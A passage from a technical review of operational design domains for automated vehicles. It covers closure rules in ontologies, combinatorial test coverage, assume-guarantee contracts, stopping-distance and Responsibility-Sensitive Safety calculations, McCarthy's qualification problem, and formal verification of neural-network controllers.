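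This becomes stricter when the data cover more than one moment. In another of the team's examples, the data for one moment describe h as a human driving a vehicle, and the data for the next moment are empty. Under the ontology, nobody can be a driver and a pedestrian at the same moment. The reasoner can therefore derive that h is not a pedestrian for at least one moment. It cannot derive that h is never a pedestrian, because h may have got out of the vehicle by the next moment.

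Shakeri's condition (pedestrian present = false) can't follow from missing records under these rules. The engineer has to add a *closure rule*, which states that a list is complete. In the notation of description logic, where ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and" and ⊥ means "nothing", the reasoner would need:

- RoadUserAhead ⊑ {v₁, v₂}
- Vehicle(v₁) and Vehicle(v₂)
- Vehicle ⊓ Pedestrian ⊑ ⊥

The first line is the closure rule. It means that every road user ahead is either v₁ or v₂. Since both are vehicles and no vehicle is a pedestrian, the reasoner can now derive that no pedestrian is ahead.

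The conclusion is only as reliable as the closure rule, which depends on the detector. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the rule will be false in one of every 1,000 scenes with a single pedestrian, and the reasoner will conclude that nobody is there. More logic won't reduce that error, so the developer needs evidence of how the detector performs at that distance, in that light and with that kind of clothing. The rule should also apply only to areas the sensors can see. If a stopped lorry hides part of the hard shoulder, whether a pedestrian is there remains unknown.

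Some of A.U.T.O.'s own definitions depend on absence in the same way. For example, a vehicle counts as driving without lights if it has no active headlamp. This can be derived only if the data include a list of all the vehicle's headlamps, a declaration that the list is complete and a record that each lamp is off. The mere lack of a record of a lit headlamp is not enough.

The open-world assumption therefore suits safety work, because it prevents a program from treating missing information as evidence of safety. But it also leaves many conditions unknown, so the designers have to decide what the car should do in those cases.

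### Generating tests from an ontology

Testers can also use an ontology to generate situations for testing. Tao, Li and colleagues (2019) combined ontologies with combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of tests from a very large number of possible ones. They applied this combined approach in industry to automatic emergency braking, from building the ontology to running the tests. Li, Tao and Wotawa extended this work in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, which treats an ontology as a formal description of entities and their interfaces, behaviours and relationships.

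An ontology for testing emergency braking might contain the ego vehicle, a pedestrian, the road and the weather. Each has attributes, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's direction, and each attribute has a few permitted values. A program converts these into a list of parameters, and a combinatorial algorithm chooses sets of values that together include the required combinations. Another program turns each set into a simulation. Testers need a separate rule for whether the ego vehicle failed, for instance by hitting the pedestrian, because an ontology of the surroundings doesn't define good driving.

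The main alternative to combinatorial testing is search-based testing, which often uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm runs some tests, scores them by how close the car came to a collision, and varies the most dangerous ones to produce the next batch. This concentrates the tests on situations where the car already does badly, rather than spreading them across the whole list of conditions as combinatorial testing does.

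Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared combinatorial and search-based testing. Combinatorial testing reached the highest coverage and could find every kind of failure in the study, provided that the tests combined enough attributes at once. Search-based testing also found various failures, depending on its coverage. The two methods seem to complement each other, and a developer could use a combinatorial set of tests to find weak areas and then a search to explore them. However, the study's list contains only failures that somebody had already found, so combinatorial testing may miss other kinds.

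### How many combinations do tests have to cover?

If an ontology gives a driving situation 12 attributes with five values each, there are 5¹², or 244,140,625, complete combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all one after another would take about 464 years.

Combinatorial testing uses a less demanding target. With *t-way coverage*, every combination of values for any t attributes appears in at least one test. For n attributes with v values each, the number of such combinations is:

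C(n, t) × vᵗ

C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from n. For pairs, C(12, 2) = 66 and 5² = 25, so there are 66 × 25 = 1,650 pairs of values.

| Attributes taken together | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,650 | 25 |
| 3 | 27,500 | 125 |
| 4 | 309,375 | 625 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 244,140,625 |

Each test covers 66 pairs of values, one for each pair of attributes, which is why so few tests are enough. The lower bound of 25 tests isn't achievable with 12 attributes, but known constructions cover all 1,650 pairs with at most 50.

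Full pairwise coverage can still miss a hazard that needs three factors. Take three attributes with two values each. The four tests below include every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Low sun | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | No | No |
| 2 | Dry | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | No | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Yes | No |

Suppose low sun delays detection of the pedestrian by a second and the wet road lengthens the stopping distance. The car can cope with either problem alone, so it stops in time in tests 2 and 3, but with both it hits the pedestrian. No test combines a wet road, low sun and a pedestrian, so the car passes all four tests even though they have 100% pairwise coverage.

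In the larger example, each test contains C(12, 3) = 220 triples of values. Fifty tests can include at most 11,000 of the 27,500 triples, so at least 60% remain untested. A developer who suspects three-factor hazards can require three-way coverage, which takes at least 125 tests and in practice more. That many tests are still easy to run in simulation, but they can miss a hazard that needs four factors.

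The count also depends on which combinations are possible. A test generator should not try to simulate falling snow at 30 °C, and if such pairs stay in the total, no set of tests can reach 100% coverage. An ontology can help remove them. For example, A.U.T.O.'s developers wanted a reasoner to answer whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together, though they did not evaluate this.

But a mistaken exclusion removes a real hazard from both the tests and the total used to calculate coverage. If an ontology excludes pedestrians from motorways because the law bans them there, the generator will never produce a person on the hard shoulder, and the developer could still report 100% coverage.

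Covering a combination with one test is also weak evidence that a learned controller can handle it, because the test uses only one value from each range, such as 43 km/h for "40 to 50", and one appearance of the scene. The network might brake for a pedestrian in a red coat but not for the same pedestrian in a grey one. If the ontology has no attribute for clothing, both tests count as the same combination. Developers can repeat each combination with random variations to better estimate how often the car fails, but this requires many more tests.

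### Can developers trace training data to the ODD?

Developers can measure the coverage of training data in the same way, by counting which combinations appear in the recordings. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to derive data requirements from the ODD. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's 2026 doctoral proposal, sets out how they might do so for emergency braking, the detection of free space around a car, and drones. It draws on objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which lists 72 for systems that use machine learning.

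Rabe represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the ego vehicle, other moving objects ("intruders") and an environment. Every moving object has a region it may occupy, a range of speeds and a family of possible paths. The environment includes limits such as a minimum light level of 500 lux. Logical constraints remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a two-lane motorway at right angles.

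A *support function* then assigns to each scenario the data points that show it. If S is the set of scenarios and D(s) is the set of data points for scenario s, two of the quality properties in the proposal can take this form:

- Completeness: D(s) is not empty for any s in S.
- Sufficient support: D(s) has at least k members for every s in S, where k is a minimum that the developer sets.

Another property, support distribution, concerns whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. By tracing between scenarios and data points, the developer can find scenarios with no data and has to collect some for them. The developer can also remove any data point that matches no scenario, because it lies outside the ODD.

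The proposal's abstract claims that datasets can be made substantially smaller without a loss of performance. The tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, three public collections of driving recordings, are still planned, so no published figures support this yet. The claim may not hold for every network. If images taken at dusk help a network recognise pedestrians by day, removing them would make it perform worse inside its ODD.

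The quality properties also need more detail before anyone can apply them. Speed is continuous, so no finite dataset can include every scenario. The developer has to divide speed into ranges, and the coverage figure depends on the width of those ranges. With one range from 0 to 60 km/h, a single recording at 20 km/h would count as complete coverage of speed.

Sufficient support can also conflict with a representative distribution. If a dataset of 100,000 images follows the frequencies on the road, a scenario that accounts for 0.01% of driving will appear in about 10 images. A developer who requires 500 has to add about 490 more, and the dataset then no longer matches those frequencies. One solution is to train and test with the extra images, but weight the test results by how often each scenario occurs on the road.

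*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* works in the opposite direction, constructing the ODD from recorded samples. Developers who combine the two approaches should not use the same recordings for both. If they define the ODD from a dataset and then measure how well that dataset covers it, coverage will be high however few real-world conditions the recordings include.

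### What can coverage show about conditions missing from the ontology?

Coverage measured against an ontology cannot show what the ontology omits. Suppose a set of tests covers all 1,650 pairs from the 12 attributes, and an engineer then adds a thirteenth, *object on the road*, with the values none, branch, tyre, cable and other. The total rises to C(13, 2) × 25 = 1,950 pairs. If the road was clear in every earlier test, those tests cover 60 of the 300 new pairs, one for each of the 60 old values combined with "none". Coverage falls from 100% to 88% (1,710 of 1,950 pairs), although neither the tests nor the car has changed. All 240 missing pairs involve an object on the road.

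A reasoner can check completeness only relative to the ontology. A.U.T.O.'s developers wanted to check whether a set of scenario classes covers every scenario the ontology allows. If the classes were "turning left" and "turning right", the check might reveal that driving straight on was missing, but only if the ontology allowed for it.

Merging many published lists helps, but lists from the same field may have the same omissions. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, combined existing taxonomies for road vehicles and found that they lacked classes of airspace, weather at different altitudes and hazards such as bird strikes. A drone could therefore achieve full coverage of a road taxonomy without any test involving a bird. These omissions are easy to see because the taxonomies were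 meant for cars, but there is no equally obvious way to find what they all omit about roads. Al-Shareefy and colleagues used engineering judgement to look for missing conditions, which is sensible but doesn't show how many remain.

The best way to address this problem is to use accidents and near misses to find what the ontology omits. Westhofen and colleagues propose searching recordings for traffic conflicts and checking whether a known phenomenon explains each one. An unexplained conflict suggests that the catalogue lacks a phenomenon. As engineers add the missing phenomena to the ontology, unexplained conflicts should become rarer, and their frequency gives some idea of how much is still missing. This is better than measuring coverage alone because the evidence comes from traffic rather than from the ontology itself.

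The argument assumes that the number of phenomena is finite and that they leave recognisable traces in the data. It also needs a strict standard for explanations, because with 628 phenomena per scene, almost any conflict will coincide with several, and unexplained conflicts could be rare even if the catalogue were badly incomplete. A phenomenon should count as an explanation only if it came before the conflict and conflicts are clearly more common when it is present. The correlation of 0.04 for blocked views would not meet that standard.

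The assumption about traces depends on the sensor. Drone video might not show a thin layer of ice. If a car slid towards a pedestrian on a frosty morning, the recording would show a high relative speed and a small distance, both of which are already in the catalogue. The software would treat the conflict as explained, so nobody would learn that the ontology needed an attribute for ice.

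## How does the domain become a precondition of a safety claim?

The ODD is the precondition of a safety claim. Developers claim that the car will behave as they describe if the conditions in the ODD hold. Computer scientists worked out how to reason about claims of this form for ordinary programs long before anyone needed them for automated cars.

### From preconditions to contracts

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that programmers now call a Hoare triple:

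P {Q} R

The Hoare triple P {Q} R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the *precondition*. Hoare's main example is a program that divides x by y, repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. He proved, without any precondition, that if the program finishes, its quotient and remainder are right. If y is 0, the program never finishes, because it keeps subtracting 0. The triple is still true, because it only concerns what holds once the program has finished. Hoare warned that his rules did not provide a way to prove that a program finishes.

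Programs can also depend on unstated facts, such as what a particular computer does when a number grows too large to store. Hoare argued that trying to prove such a program correct would expose the dependence, because the proof would fail without an axiom about the machine. The programmer would then have to state that axiom as a precondition.

Two of his rules are useful for cars. The first is that if P is enough for a result, so is any condition that implies P. A developer who has proved a claim for all motorways therefore doesn't need a new proof for motorways in daylight. The second is that when two programs run in sequence, the result proved for the first must establish the precondition of the second. If the braking software relies on every stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead being detected, someone has to show that the detection software detects them all.

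A driving controller keeps reacting to its surroundings rather than computing one answer and finishing, so engineers usually state its precondition and result as an *assume-guarantee contract*. The contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is a guarantee about the system. A system satisfies it if G holds in every run in which A holds, written A → G. For an automated car, the ODD serves as A.

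When the assumption A is false, the formula A → G is true whether or not the car meets the guarantee G. The contract therefore guarantees nothing outside the ODD, where a car satisfies it whether it stops smoothly or hits a queue of traffic at full speed. If an ODD contradicts itself, it contains no situations, and any car would satisfy the contract.

The contract must also handle assumptions that fail partway through a run. Suppose the assumption A requires a dry road, and a car crashes in the fifth second of a run, then slides onto ice in the tenth. If A covers the whole run, the ice makes A false, and the contract counts as satisfied despite the crash. Engineers avoid this by requiring the guarantee G to hold at each moment if A has held up to then.

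The duty to reach a minimal risk condition needs a second contract, with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee. For example, the car might guarantee that it will pull over within a minute of heavy rain starting, on the assumption that its tyres still grip.

### How much grip does the motorway example need?

Shakeri's motorway system may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians, at no more than 60 km/h. Let G be the guarantee that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. Suppose that it detects the obstacle 60 metres ahead and takes 0.5 seconds to start braking. On a level road, its stopping distance is:

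d = vρ + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is the reaction time, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The car cannot brake harder than μg. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the car travels 8.3 metres before it brakes. If μ is 0.7, an example value for dry asphalt, braking takes another 20.2 metres and the car stops after a total of about 29 metres. If μ is 0.15, an example value for ice, braking takes 94.4 metres and the total is about 103 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h.

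Setting d to 60 metres gives the lowest friction at which the guarantee holds:

μ = v²/(2g(60 − vρ)) = 277.8/(2 × 9.81 × 51.7) ≈ 0.274

The claim therefore holds only if friction is at least about 0.28, but the specification doesn't specify friction. Under the permissive rule that Shakeri adopts, this omission means the ODD includes ice. The contract is then false, because in some situations that satisfy A, no controller could stop in time. Attempting the proof reveals the missing condition, as with Hoare's machine axioms.

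The developer can add μ ≥ 0.28 to the ODD or make the car slow down on slippery roads. At 45 km/h, the car would stop within 60 metres even at a friction coefficient of 0.15, but driving that slowly on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind.

Friction is an awkward ODD condition because a camera can't measure it directly, so the developer might prefer "surface = dry". Hoare's first rule allows this substitution only if every dry surface provides a friction of at least 0.28. Engineers have to establish that by measuring the friction between tyres and roads, and spilled diesel on a dry road might be an exception.

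The threshold of 0.28 also depends on other conditions that the specification omits:

| Change to the example | Friction needed, at least |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Reaction time of 1.0 s | 0.33 |
| Detection range of 50 m | 0.34 |
| 4% downhill slope | 0.32 |
| All three changes together | 0.47 |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The obstacle in this example stays still, but most road users move, and the car's guarantee then depends on what they do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to address this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

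Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car never *causes* a collision, provided that other road users behave within certain limits. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway may have nowhere to go if one of them swerves. Its five informal rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to take right of way that others haven't given, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another.

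The team wanted a proof because they thought test driving could not provide enough evidence. They estimated the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and argued that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which developers would have to repeat after any change to the planning software.

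The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling the same way in one lane. In simplified notation, it is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 60 km/h |
| u | Speed of the front car | 60 km/h |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
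| a | The most the rear car may accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least the rear car will brake after its response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | The most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as B allows while the rear car keeps accelerating for the whole response time and then brakes only as hard as b requires. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops. With the example values, which are not from the paper, d is about 30 metres.

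If the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate by no more than a during its response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period begins as the gap becomes unsafe, when the car still has just enough room to stop, so it gets through that period without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. The ego vehicle can keep the computation manageable by applying the rule to each surrounding car separately and obeying the strictest limit.

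*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further by describing the same-lane case with a hybrid model and giving a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that no collision occurs. It also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, so engineers can run the code in a simulator and measure how well the simulated cars match the model. Machine checking makes an error in the mathematics much less likely, but it does not show that real drivers stay within the limits.

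The rear car's developer can control or at least test a, b and ρ, which describe that car, but B describes somebody else's car. If B is set to 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the front car stops about 3.5 metres sooner than expected, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 19 km/h. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than it could by braking. To allow for that, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which would increase the gap in the example from 30 to 48 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

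The same condition on friction is implicit in b. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the RSS formula reduces to the stopping distance, with b in place of μg. A car that must brake at 4 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.41. The RSS paper allows different values for wet, icy and snowy roads, so a developer could choose b for each surface in the ODD.

### What may a car assume about others?

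IEEE, a professional engineering association that writes standards, has turned limits like B into a standard list. IEEE (2022) published the current edition, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022, and an amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and kinds of road user. In May 2026 the amendment's approved draft was on sale, and IEEE (2026) planned to issue the formal text that summer.

The standard describes common driving scenarios and, for each one, the assumptions that developers must consider about other people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". When the ego vehicle follows another vehicle, the developer has to assume an upper limit (B in the formula above) on how hard the vehicle in front will brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the developer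 needs limits on the pedestrian's speed, response time and change of direction.

These assumptions are separate from the ODD, which covers the kinds of road user that may appear but not how they behave. The A in a contract for driving in traffic therefore includes the ODD, limits on other people's behaviour, and facts about the car, such as its detection range.

For the person on the hard shoulder, this means the developer can allow pedestrians and assume a maximum speed for them, instead of requiring that none be present. A literature review by the working group found an average of 1.5 m/s for people at a crossing without signals, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing illegally at junctions, and in one group of sources a maximum of 12.4 m/s, which is about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run. The motorway car takes 2.9 seconds to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road. In that time,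 a person could cover about 4 metres at the first speed, 13 at the second and 36 at the third. If the developer assumed 12.4 m/s, the car would have to slow down for almost anyone it could see near the road.

IEEE 2846 requires the developer to consider a limit. Choosing its value is a separate step, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and checking values. The overview of the draft cites two existing rules as precedents. A German regulation allows a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², while a UN regulation on lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The German rule is a good precedent, but the UN figure concerns how hard the automated car itself brakes, so it is little help in predicting how hard other vehicles will brake.

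Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide these values, but in May 2026 the working group's eight voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attended occasionally as observers. According to the group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard also doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore make every assumption on the list and still hit a pedestrian whom its network failed to detect.

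### The qualification problem

Grip, gradient, detection range and other drivers' braking have all turned out to be preconditions of one simple guarantee. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, a paper of 1980, argued that this happens with any real action. His example is crossing a river in a rowing boat, and he called the difficulty the *qualification problem*. The argument has these steps:

1. An action succeeds only under certain conditions. To cross the river, the rower needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other.
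2. Whatever list of conditions someone writes, another person can think of one that is missing.
3. Each addition makes the list harder to use, because the rower would have to check every item before setting off.
4. No usable list therefore contains all the conditions for success, and anyone who predicts that the action will succeed relies on some that they haven't stated.

The *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of the same McCarthy paper illustrates the second step with a man who rejects the solution to a river-crossing puzzle. He asks why the travellers don't use a bridge or a helicopter, then objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The same man could accept friction of 0.28 on the motorway, ask about the gradient, and then about overheated brakes or a plastic sheet blowing across the camera.

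The second step is the most open to challenge. McCarthy supports it with examples, which show that people keep finding new conditions but don't prove that the list is endless. A single physical quantity can also replace a long list of causes. The friction condition μ ≥ 0.28 covers ice, oil, wet leaves and worn tyres, as well as causes of poor grip that nobody has thought of. ODD authors would do well to look for such quantities, but they can't make conditions completely general. The most general condition, "nothing prevents the car from stopping", covers every possible cause but gives an engineer nothing to measure.

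### Default reasoning, evidence and monitoring

McCarthy's own reply was *default reasoning*, which assumes that nothing prevents the action unless the known facts imply that something does. He formalised this as *circumscription*, which assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that the facts imply must have it. If the facts list three blocks, it follows by circumscription that there are no others. Applied to the previous section's records of a lorry and a van, circumscription would supply the closure rule that no other road user is ahead.

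McCarthy's *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* explains that adding a fact, such as a fourth block, can invalidate a circumscriptive conclusion, whereas new facts never invalidate a proof in ordinary logic. He therefore considered such conclusions safe in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, but only conjectures in real life. A driving simulator is like a puzzle because it contains only what its programmers put in. On the road, default reasoning lets a car start moving without checking for every conceivable obstacle, but it can't serve as evidence of safety because it treats an undetected pedestrian as absent.

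Developers can instead justify each assumption with evidence, for example by measuring friction on the actual motorway through a winter. If a proof covers every case in which A holds, the remaining risk is at most the probability that A fails. But the developer has to measure that probability in the situations where A matters, such as emergencies. If friction is below 0.28 for 0.2% of driving time, it may be below 0.28 in a much larger share of emergencies, because ice causes crashes that leave stationary cars in the road.

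McCarthy doubted that probabilities could solve the qualification problem, because people usually don't consider the bridge or the sea monster at all, let alone assign them a low probability. His objection is weaker for ice, which road authorities record, than for a hazard that appears in no data. Developers can use evidence to support the assumptions they have listed, but not to assign a probability to one that nobody has written down.

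The third reply is to monitor the assumptions while the car drives and to stop relying on the guarantee when one of them fails. Most monitors also need a list of what to check. A partial exception is a monitor that detects an effect without identifying its cause, in the spirit of McCarthy's proposal that formal languages should be able to express "something wrong with the boat". Such a monitor can detect that the car is slowing less than it should under hard braking, whether the cause is ice, oil or a brake fault. But it can do this only after the car has started to brake. In the motorway example, the car then has 52 metres left and needs 94 metres to stop on ice.

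## What has been proved about neural-network controllers within a bounded domain?

Researchers have proved properties of neural-network controllers whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. Some of these proofs cover operation for an unlimited time. Proofs about networks that take camera images cover far less. Most concern tiny changes to one recorded image, and the rest rely on a second model of how a scene produces an image.

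### The basic query

A contract for a learned controller needs a proof that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Testing can't provide this proof because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A *verifier* searches the region for an input that violates the property, and either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

Take a toy braking controller with one input, the gap d in metres to a stationary obstacle, and one output, the braking b in m/s²:

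- h₁ = max(0, 60 − d)
- h₂ = max(0, 20 − d)
- b = 0.2h₁ − 0.2h₂

Many neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). For example, a braking network of this kind might not brake at a gap of 60 metres, brake at 8 m/s² at 20 metres, and hold that value at shorter gaps. One property to verify is that it brakes at 6 m/s² or more whenever the gap is 30 metres or less.

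A quick method is to calculate bounds. For gaps from 0 to 30 metres, h₁ is between 30 and 60 and h₂ is between 0 and 20, so b is between 2 and 12. This range includes values below 6, so it doesn't answer the question. It is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on d. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the answer:

- If d ≤ 20, then b = 0.2(60 − d) − 0.2(20 − d) = 8.
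- If 20 ≤ d ≤ 30, then h₂ = 0 and b = 0.2(60 − d), which is between 6 and 8.

The property therefore holds at every gap in the region. It would fail if the region extended to 35 metres, because b is only 5 there.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these by calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive. They can also split the input region, which is easier when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller regions. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs, and halving each range would give 2¹²²⁸⁸ regions.

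### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table that gave the best advice for each situation, but at more than 2 gigabytes, it might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory, which can be any of the five, and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

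Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a solver that puts off splitting a ReLU for as long as it can. Often, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. One of the ten input regions was:

- 1,500 ft ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 ft
- −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians, so the intruder is almost straight ahead
- heading ≥ 3.10 radians, so it is flying towards the aircraft
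- own speed ≥ 980 ft/s
- intruder's speed ≥ 960 ft/s

This domain is defined by a list of comparisons joined by "and", like Shakeri's ODD specification. Katz and colleagues proved that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score within it for any of the 42 networks they checked, which took just under eight hours altogether. But the aircraft in this domain are less than a second apart, approaching each other at more than 1,900 ft/s, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only 3° per second. The proof rules out a gross error in the advice, but it doesn't show that the aircraft would avoid each other.

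| Situation and property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | Proved for all |
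| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, which the team discovered only because the proof failed. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

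### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including the five that Reluplex could not answer, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The time limit was 116 seconds per query, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours for each of its 41 proofs in the first row of the table. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors.

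The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These totals don't predict how a verifier would do on a new controller, because the competing teams vote on which sets of queries to include.

The competition also includes much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, but each query covers only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. No tool proved any of the 45 queries about three networks that recognise road signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. For a query to hold, the classification had to stay the same when every pixel could change by a small amount, never more than 15 brightness levels. The counterexamples exist even though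 the best of the three networks classifies 96% of German test images correctly.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In one set of 200 queries about image networks, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT did far worse than α,β-CROWN on other image networks. The designers of the 200-query set had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed.

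Rounding is another source of error. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers want to eventually require each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### From one decision to a whole journey

Each of these queries concerns a single decision, but a controller makes many in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. *Closed-loop* verification therefore checks the network together with a model of how the vehicle moves.

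One method is *reachability analysis*, which starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach next. Suppose the toy controller's car is travelling at 10 to 11 m/s, the gap is 28 to 32 metres, and the controller chooses a braking value and holds it for half a second. The braking is between 5.6 and 6.4 m/s². After half a second, the speed is between 6.8 and 8.2 m/s and the gap is between 23.2 and 27.8 metres. The verifier repeats this calculation from the new set. If no set includes a gap of zero, the car cannot hit the obstacle in the period covered.

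The calculated range for the gap is slightly wider than the true range of 23.3 to 27.7 metres, because the calculation ignores the fact that the weakest braking never occurs at the shortest gap. Such errors are harmless in one step but accumulate over many, until the sets include collisions that could never happen. Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other, so the errors grow more slowly, but they still grow.

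Reachability analysis also covers only a fixed period, often just seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that adaptive cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. They instead reuse an existing proof that doesn't involve a neural network. *Differential dynamic logic* describes programs that control continuous motion, and it is the logic used by KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the machine-checked RSS proof.

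For a car that follows another car moving at constant speed, the method has four steps:

1. Prove that a *control envelope* is safe. The envelope gives all the accelerations that a controller may choose in each state. Full braking is always allowed, and other choices are allowed only if the gap is large enough.
2. Find an *invariant* for that proof, which is a set of states that the car never leaves while it obeys the envelope. In the simplest case, the invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the hardest braking.
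3. Convert the envelope into a formula that is true or false for any state and chosen acceleration.
4. Use a verifier to check that the network's choice satisfies the formula in every state that belongs to the invariant.

The fourth step repeats the basic query with the invariant as the input region. If the network passes, each of its outputs keeps the car inside the invariant, so by induction the car is safe for an unlimited time, as in the RSS proof.

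The term v² causes a practical difficulty because the verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear conditions. Their algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines, divides the problem into linear queries, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For their aircraft study, this produced about 19,000 queries, where a simpler method could have produced 39 trillion. Standard verifiers have begun to handle nonlinear conditions. The 2026 competition introduced a query format that allows them, and α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries in a nonlinear cruise-control set, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for 16.

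### Cruise control, an airship and two aircraft

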